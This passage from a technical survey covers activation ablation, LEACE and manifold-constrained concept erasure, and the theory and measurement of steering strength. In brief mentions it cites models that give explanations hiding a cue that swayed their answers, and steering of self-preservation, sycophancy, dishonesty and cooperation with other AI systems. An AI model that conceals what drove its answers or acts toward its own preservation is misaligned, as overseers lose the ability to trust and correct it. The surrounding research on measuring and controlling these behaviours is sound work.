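Suppose the final stream has length 300 and a component contributes a vector of length 150, perpendicular to everything else. Removing that component reduces the length to $\sqrt{300^2-150^2} \approx 260$, so $g \approx 300/260 \approx 1.15$. Every other component then appears 15% more important, although its output hasn't changed. Removing a single direction usually changes the length much less. For example, removing a projection of length 43 from an activation of length 300 gives $g \approx 1.01$.

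Ahmad and colleagues measured this factor in three of their models. It was at most 1.08 at $\kappa = -1$ and ranged from 0.89 to 1.16 over all the strengths they tried. For the three prominent units they checked, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. Multiplying by a positive factor also cannot turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one.

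These small numbers apply to swaps, which replace one value with another and can increase the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues expect normalisation to have a real effect in deletions, where earlier work attributed part of self-repair to it. The remedy is to divide by the RMS stored from the unablated run. The difference between the results with and without this change shows how much of the ablation's effect came from the final rescaling.

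### The smallest edit that removes linear information

If the goal is to hide a concept, removing the difference-of-means direction may change far more than it needs to. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the smallest sufficient edit. For a yes-or-no concept, let $v$ be the difference between the two groups' mean activations, no longer scaled to length 1. With $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance,

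$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\;v.$$

This formula gives the same result for both groups' means. Once the means are equal, no linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer. Of all affine maps that make the means equal, LEACE has the smallest average squared edit.

Setting the projection onto $v$ to its mean also makes the two group means equal, and it moves activations along the same direction. The difference lies in how far each activation moves. The average squared lengths are

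$$\text{LEACE: } \frac{\|v\|_2^2}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}, \qquad\qquad \text{projection to the mean: } \frac{v^\top\Sigma\,v}{\|v\|_2^2}.$$

In the earlier two-axis example, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, suppose the group means differ by 0.1 on each entry. Setting the projection to its mean makes a typical edit of 7.07, nearly all of it from variation in the first entry that is unrelated to the concept. LEACE makes a typical edit of 0.14. How far it moves each activation depends almost entirely on the second entry, where the groups differ by a full standard deviation. This reduction in edit size depends on a good estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

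LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one group's activations are spread evenly around a ring and the other's lie at its centre. The two means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a non-linear classifier can easily separate the groups.

### Erasure along the natural distribution

Removing non-linear information takes larger or repeated edits, which can damage other concepts. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) proposes the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis: among interventions with the same effect on a target concept, those that stay on the manifold of natural activations preserve other concepts better.

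Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a small non-linear network to detect the concept, and compute the gradient of its output at each activation. They retrain this network every eight rounds.
2. Find the natural activations nearest to the one being edited, and compute the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the gradient along those directions, with more weight on the directions that vary most. Scale the result to length 1 and call it $u$.
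4. Move the activation along $u$ by at most a set fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.

They write the last step as $h - \lambda(h\cdot u)u$, which has the form of partial ablation, but $\lambda$ averaged 29 in the text experiments, so a typical step goes far past the point where the projection is zero. The distance to the neighbours limits the edit.

The main experiments covered sycophancy, gender and safety in 13 language models. For each of the 39 combinations of concept and model, Avitan and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited activations, one for the target concept and one for a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. After LEACE alone, the non-linear classifier was about 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

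To test the constraint, they compared the full version of their method, which starts with LEACE and a second simple correction, with a version that followed the unrestricted gradient. The table gives the target classifier's average remaining advantage in percentage points, with the number of combinations that met the limit in brackets:

| Allowed loss of control accuracy | Constrained | Unconstrained |
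|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

The unconstrained figures get worse under looser limits because harder combinations enter the average. The constrained method clearly wins, but this test fixes the allowed damage to other concepts and compares how much of the target remains, whereas the hypothesis is about the damage at a matched effect on the target. Both describe the same trade-off, but a direct test would compare control accuracy between edits that leave equal target information. The best round for each limit was also picked using the test data, so the near-perfect scores are somewhat optimistic.

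The size of the steps is a more serious problem. To make the step sizes comparable, the unconstrained version used $\lambda = 29.31$, the average from the constrained version, for every activation. But the length of a step is $\lambda\,|h\cdot u|$. Suppose two activations have projections of 0.1 and 10, and the constrained version moves each by 1. Then $\lambda$ is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, with an average of 5.05. Using that average for both gives steps of about 0.5 and 50. The unconstrained version may have done more damage because some of its steps were much longer. The results support the method as a whole, including its limit on step length, better than they support the claim that the step's direction must follow the manifold.

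These measurements also come from classifiers applied to the edited activations, so they don't show how a language model would behave if it continued its computation from those activations.

### Auditing the edits

A control that removes a random direction has the same weakness. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection of an activation of length 300 onto a random direction is typically about 4.7, whereas the projection onto the French direction was 43. If removing the French direction changes the output and removing a random one doesn't, the ninefold difference in size may fully explain the result. Moving the activation a distance of 43 in a random direction is a better control for size. Removing a random direction is still useful for checking whether the procedure itself has an effect.

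Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, audited edit sizes in a study of how models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned it. To find out whether the explanation still depended on the cue internally, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that encode which option the cue named. One intervention removed the activation's projection onto such a direction, and another replaced the projection with its value under a cue for a different option.

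There were two controls. One was a direction from the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels, and the other was a random direction drawn with the natural covariance. All directions had length 1, but the edits did not have equal lengths. This is the median length of the control edits relative to the cue edits:

| Model and intervention | Scrambled labels | Random, natural covariance |
|---|---|---|
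| Llama-3.2-3B, removal | 0.83–1.04 | about 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, removal | 0.88–1.23 | 0.83–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacement | 0.36–0.39 | 0.08–0.09 |

The largest effect, from removing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. Because the effects were so small, Eftekharizadeh checked for a numerical floor by computing the outputs in 32-bit precision, and confirmed that the smallest effect of interest was four to five orders of magnitude above the resolution of the measurement. Replacing an activation with its own value changed nothing, which shows that the intervention code works but is little evidence about rounding, since identical inputs give identical outputs at any precision. The text of the explanations was much less sensitive than the probabilities. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements on the text showed a change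 of exactly zero.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction had a larger effect than the random direction, even though the random edits were nearly twice as long. The scrambled-label direction, with edits about as long as the cue's, reproduced 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect, so most of that effect had little to do with which option the cue named. Comparing the cue direction only with a random one would not have shown this, even if the edits had been the same size.

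Llama-3.2-1B had the opposite problem. Replacing the projection had a larger effect than either control, and the result met the standard Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, but the cue edits were about three times as long as the scrambled ones and twelve times as long as the random ones. Some imbalance is almost unavoidable with this intervention. The cue direction comes from the differences between activations under different cues, so exchanging the cue changes the projection onto that direction much more than the projection onto an arbitrary one. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass but doesn't attribute it to the cue, because the difference in edit length could explain it. Rerunning the controls with edits as long as the cue edits would settle whether it does.

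## Strong steering: behaviour gained and capability lost

An ablation is complete once the projection has been removed, but a steering coefficient can keep growing. As it grows, the target behaviour usually becomes more common, other abilities decline, and eventually the output stops depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the first two effects for a simplified model and the third for real transformers.

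### A simplified model of steering

The simplified model is close to a lookup table. Every prompt $c$ in the training data has its own vector $h_c$, which training can set freely, and a matrix $W$ turns this vector into logits, $Wh_c$. There are no blocks and no normalisation. The proofs also assume that:

- each token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, and each prompt contains tokens from a single concept;
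- a token has one probability after prompts about its own concept and a lower one after all other prompts;
- training has reproduced these probabilities exactly.

Real prompts mix concepts, and few concepts correspond to a fixed list of words. The assumptions do make the effect of steering easy to calculate, though. The steering vector is the difference of means between prompts about the target concept and other prompts. Since the logits are linear in $h_c$, adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, up to a constant that cancels in the softmax. Here $M(z)$ is the average of $\log p(z)$ over the prompts about the concept minus its average over the others. The steered probability and its slope are

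$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad \frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average itself rises as probability moves to tokens with high $M$, and it eventually overtakes every token except those with the very highest $M$. Most token probabilities therefore rise and then fall.

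Here is a made-up vocabulary of three tokens, in which the tokens with $M = 2$ and $M = 1$ belong to the target concept:

| $\alpha$ | $M = 2$ | $M = 1$ | $M = 0$ | Target concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 66% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The token with $M = 1$ peaks at $\alpha = 2.25$, where the average reaches 1, while the concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-curve. In general, if $F$ is the total probability of a concept's tokens,

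$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F}{1-F} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M \mid \text{in the concept}] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M \mid \text{outside it}].$$

Under the assumptions, $M$ is positive for every target token and zero or negative for every other token, so the target concept gains at every strength.

Other words can also become more likely as steering strength increases, but only up to a point. If the prompt is sad and the vector points from sadness to joy, neutral words initially gain probability because sad words lose it. The neutral words always peak before the joyful words do. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest $M$ eventually loses all its probability. According to the paper's commentary, it returns to its unsteered value, but the limit in the theorem is zero. The positions of the peaks depend on the prompt, so the best strength should too.

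For small $\alpha$, the cross-entropy rises by

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_p(M)\big].$$

This is the earlier approximation for KL divergence, $\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)$, averaged over prompts, with $\Delta z = \alpha M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance follows more from the assumption of perfect training than from anything specific to steering. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss on its data, so changing its outputs can't reduce that loss. If a real model predicts some kind of text imperfectly, a little steering could slightly improve its predictions on that text.

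At large $\alpha$, the loss in the simplified model keeps growing roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, because steering makes the right token less and less likely. In real models, the loss levels off because of normalisation.

### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

In a transformer, the steered logits are

$$W\,\text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big),$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of the later blocks' updates. Because each block normalises its input, these updates have a limited length however large $\alpha$ is. The term $\alpha v$ has no such limit and eventually dwarfs the other two. The final normalisation then divides out its length and leaves only its direction:

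$$W\,\text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big) \;\to\; W\,\text{Norm}(\pm v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \pm\infty.$$

The prompt affects only $h$ and $R(\alpha)$, so it no longer has any influence. The model predicts the same next-token distribution whatever the text. Raising $\alpha$ further barely changes that distribution, so the model's cross-entropy levels off.

The prompt's influence fades gradually as steering gets stronger. If the displacement is perpendicular to the rest of the final stream and $\eta$ times as long, the rest makes up a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ of the normalised vector's length. This fraction is 71% at $\eta = 1$, 10% at $\eta = 10$ and 1% at $\eta = 100$. The later blocks make the influence fade faster, because they also receive an activation that consists mostly of $v$.

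The words that appear under extreme steering are the tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix align best with $v$, and one can find them without running the model. So if a model repeats "ecstatic" at an enormous coefficient, that is little evidence of how it uses the concept of joy.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They computed each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that either expressed its opposite or came from an empty prompt.

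The results for cross-entropy fit best. In all the models it was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths.

To check whether token probabilities rise and then fall, they plotted the eight tokens most likely at $\alpha = 200$. Most had peaked at a smaller $\alpha$, and a few rose throughout. The plots leave out any token that rose and vanished well before $\alpha = 200$, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is. The theory was only partly right about which tokens dominate. These were generally the tokens with extreme $M$ when the vector came from the last layer, but not when it came from a middle layer.

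The S-curve for the whole concept held more often than not, with several kinds of exception:

- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the tokens it promoted often had nothing to do with the concept.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave less regular curves than joy.
- At some strengths punctuation became the most likely output, so the concept's share dipped.
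- In Gemma 3 1B, the judge model counted texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise. Clearer instructions with counterexamples removed most of it.

The standard instructions told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. The outputs at the top of an S-curve can therefore be nonsense that mentions joy, for example, and detecting this requires a separate measure of quality.

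### The validity-decay account

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, trace the damage to where the activation ends up. In their account, steering pushes activations out of the region that natural activations occupy, and the later layers process them less and less reliably. A validity factor between 0 and 1 represents this:

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

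Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation best fits the natural region, $L$ sets how far steering can go before validity drops, and $p$ sets how steeply it drops. All three can differ between positive and negative steering.

They measure the effects with two matched answers to the same question, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them, which stands for its ability to do the task at all. The formulas are

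$$\text{preference} = (a\alpha + b)\,D(\alpha) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = u\,D(\alpha) + w.$$

Steering changes preference directly through $a\alpha$, and the loss of validity weakens both.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly linearly with steering strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. Fitted curves had an $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. The shapes were similar when Xu and colleagues scaled learned changes to the weights instead of a steering vector.

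The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, six of them in $D$, and the measured curves are smooth. The fits also infer $D$ from the same curves it is meant to explain, without measuring how far the activations are from natural ones. The utility measure is also questionable for free text, where any two particular answers are extremely unlikely and many others would be just as good.

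### Where the two explanations disagree

In the simplified model, the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$ without bound. With validity decay, the steering term $a\alpha D(\alpha)$ scales as $\alpha^{1-2p}$ at large strengths. It falls towards zero if $p$ is above ½, levels off if $p$ is ½, and keeps rising, but more and more slowly, if $p$ is below ½. The measured preference curves level off, which rules out the simplified model at large strengths. This doesn't establish validity decay, because normalisation also makes the logits level off.

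A better test would be to measure the level at which preference settles. If the limit above holds, that level should be the same for every prompt and should be possible to calculate from $v$. If validity decays with $p$ above ½, preference should instead return to the offset $c$, even if $v$ strongly favours the concept.

The explanations also differ near $\alpha = 0$. Under the theorem, a perfectly trained model has its lowest loss at exactly $\alpha = 0$, whereas validity decay allows the best point to be elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that slight steering sometimes increased utility. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since real models aren't perfectly trained and utility is a different measure from loss.

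They disagree most about what causes the damage. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the damage depends only on how much the output probabilities change. Suppose someone replaces an activation with one from an unrelated prompt. The new activation is natural and therefore valid, but the model continues the wrong text and its loss is high. So leaving the natural region can't be the only way steering does harm, though it may still explain why two vectors that promote a concept equally can differ in how incoherent they make the text.

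### Choosing strengths under a capability budget

Neither theory gives a steering strength for a particular model. Raj uses an experiment to find the strength that changes a behaviour most while keeping the loss of capability within a set limit. The experiment covered 56 combinations of four models (7 to 8 billion parameters each), seven behaviours and two steering directions. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and cooperating with other AI systems.

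For each combination, the procedure was:

1. Compute a difference-of-means vector at every layer from one part of the data.
2. On a second part, choose the layer where steering has the largest effect. This starts with $\alpha = \pm 1$ at every layer, followed by nine values from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one.
3. At the chosen layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense).
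4. Discard a strength if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval on any benchmark shows a loss larger than the budget, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
5. Of the remaining strengths, keep the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none helps.
6. Test this setting on new questions, without any further changes.

A setting survived the final test if it still clearly changed the behaviour and again met the budget on all three benchmarks.

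| Budget | Combinations with a non-zero strength | Survived the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on the new data, but only 9 met the capability limits again.

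Part of that failure comes from having too few questions. Suppose a setting does no harm overall but turns 2% of the answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 1,500 questions, the change in accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.04/1500}$, or 0.52 points, so the confidence interval reaches about 1 point below the estimate. The setting then passes a 1-point budget only if measured accuracy doesn't fall, which is about an even chance. It has to pass three benchmarks, and ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 questions in the final test. If the results are independent, the setting's chance of passing all three is about 10%, compared with over 99% under a 3-point budget.

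Choosing the strongest setting that passes adds to the problem, because it favours settings close to the limit, including some that passed by luck. The survival rate of 37.5% therefore doesn't mean that the other settings reduced accuracy by more than a point, and Raj also warns against this reading.

### Controls matched by length and by disturbance

The three budgets produced 109 distinct non-zero settings, the ones in which random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on average. Raj also tested two other kinds of control, with 20 directions of each kind per setting:

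| Control | Average gain | Settings where the learned vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Vector from the same data with shuffled labels, same length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random direction, same KL divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

For the last control, Raj adjusted the length of each random push until its effect on the model's predictions, measured on 48 prompts about other behaviours, was within 10% of the learned vector's. This deals with the objection that a random push disturbs the output less than a learned vector of the same length.

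Random directions could have large effects and still average near zero, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their effects would roughly cancel. The percentiles are more informative, although they are rough with only 20 directions. They show that shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, and in Llama 3.1 the learned vector beat them in only 53% of settings. A vector from shuffled labels still combines real differences between answers, so it may affect the choice of answer more than an arbitrary direction would.

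### Losses outside the budget

A budget limits losses only on the measures it includes. The 3-point budget included neither perplexity on Wikipedia text nor accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. At the strengths chosen under this budget, perplexity rose by 6.6% on average and GSM8K accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

The maths result is uncertain for any single setting, because Raj used only 64 questions and just 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop. All the conditions used the same 64 questions, so averaging across them doesn't remove the effect of which questions happened to be chosen. A larger loss on maths is still plausible, because the model has to write a solution over many tokens and one mistake can make the answer wrong, whereas the protected benchmarks require only a single choice.

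The increase in perplexity followed the relative dose closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Perplexity may therefore reveal a loss of capability earlier than a benchmark score, which changes only when an answer changes.

Effects measured on multiple-choice questions also didn't always carry over to free text. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
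|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering against hallucination increased it as much as steering towards it did. General damage to the model's answers would produce this pattern.

### Varying the strength by token

A fixed coefficient also changes tokens that don't need steering. In-Distribution Steering avoids some of this by calculating how far each activation can move. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead put a gate in front of an existing steering method:

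$$h \leftarrow \big(1-\gamma(h)\big)\,h + \gamma(h)\,T(h).$$

Here $T(h)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, and $\gamma(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 from a small classifier at that layer. The classifiers are trained on 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. If $T$ adds $\alpha v$, the displacement becomes $\gamma(h)\,\alpha v$, which is close to zero on text the classifier labels neutral.

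They tested this by making three models less toxic. For every method, they picked the strength with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The toxicity scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means, fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
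| Difference of means with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| MERA (floor on a projection) | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST (switches steering on or off) | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gate also improved two other steering methods in all three models. However, the gate is mostly closed on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions because they are neutral. A gated method can therefore steer much harder on toxic text without using up the budget, and these two measures don't show whether the model's continuations of toxic text remain coherent. In a demonstration with bananas in place of toxicity, the model continued a prompt about a monkey eating bananas with nonsense about files and a variable called $m$.

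Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, let the strength depend on the projection $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, and used steering to restore honesty and compassion. A classifier supplied a threshold $\tau$ between good and bad answers. Both of their rules leave an activation alone if $\rho$ is above $\tau$. Below it, the target rule moves the projection to a fixed value $s$, and the mirror rule reflects it to the other side of the threshold:

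$$\text{target: } \delta = (s-\rho)\,\hat v, \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } \delta = 2\alpha(\tau-\rho)\,\hat v.$$

Each rule's settings were chosen to maximise honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. Both rules and a fixed coefficient recovered much of the lost behaviour. But the fixed coefficient lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, while the mirror rule preserved them best. In multi-turn conversations, the fixed coefficient caused the most repetition and the mirror rule the least. When the simulated user was in distress, coherence under the fixed coefficient declined over the ten turns.

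The target rule reduced capability in one case, honesty in Llama. Neutral text in that case had projections near or below the threshold, so the rule steered it as if it were dishonest. For example, if $\tau = 0$ and $s = 10$, the target rule moves a neutral token with a projection of −1 by 11, whereas the mirror rule with $\alpha = 1$ moves it by 2. A badly placed threshold does less harm if the displacement grows from zero at the threshold than if it jumps there.

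Both papers adjust the steering strength according to whether a token seems to need steering. Neither tests the prediction, from the theory of token peaks, that the best strength differs between prompts that do need it.

### A procedure for choosing a strength

For practitioners, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that stays within a quality budget. Adding Raj's separation between selection and testing gives a procedure for someone who wants to control a model's behaviour:

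1. **Set the budget first.** Decide how to measure the behaviour, which capabilities to protect and how much loss is acceptable. Include a task with long written answers, since multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to those.
2. **Split the data.** Use separate examples to build the vector, choose the layer, choose the strength and run the final test.
3. **Sweep the relative dose.** Measure activation lengths on the tokens that steering will change. Doubling the dose from 0.02 to 1.28 takes seven values and covers most of the range in published work.
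4. **Find the upper limit.** Look for the lowest dose at which a few tokens take nearly all the probability, unrelated prompts get nearly the same predictions, or answers don't end. Search only below it.
5. **Apply the budget.** Run the same questions with and without steering, and discard any dose whose confidence interval allows too large a loss. If steering changes whether 4% of answers are right, a harmless dose needs about 3,100 questions to pass a 1-point budget on one benchmark 80% of the time. A 3-point budget needs about 350.
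6. **Prefer the weaker dose.** Choose the smallest one whose effect is within one standard error of the best, as Bonás and colleagues do for tool calls. If no dose helps, leave the model unsteered.
7. **Try a gate if neutral text is the problem.** When damage to neutral text rules out every useful dose, use a gate or the mirror rule. Check where ordinary text falls relative to the threshold, and measure coherence on the text that does get steered.
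8. **Test once.** Fix every setting, then use new questions, free-text answers and conversations of several turns. Compare the vector with controls matched by length and by KL divergence. If the setting fails, report the failure, and use fresh test data for any second attempt.
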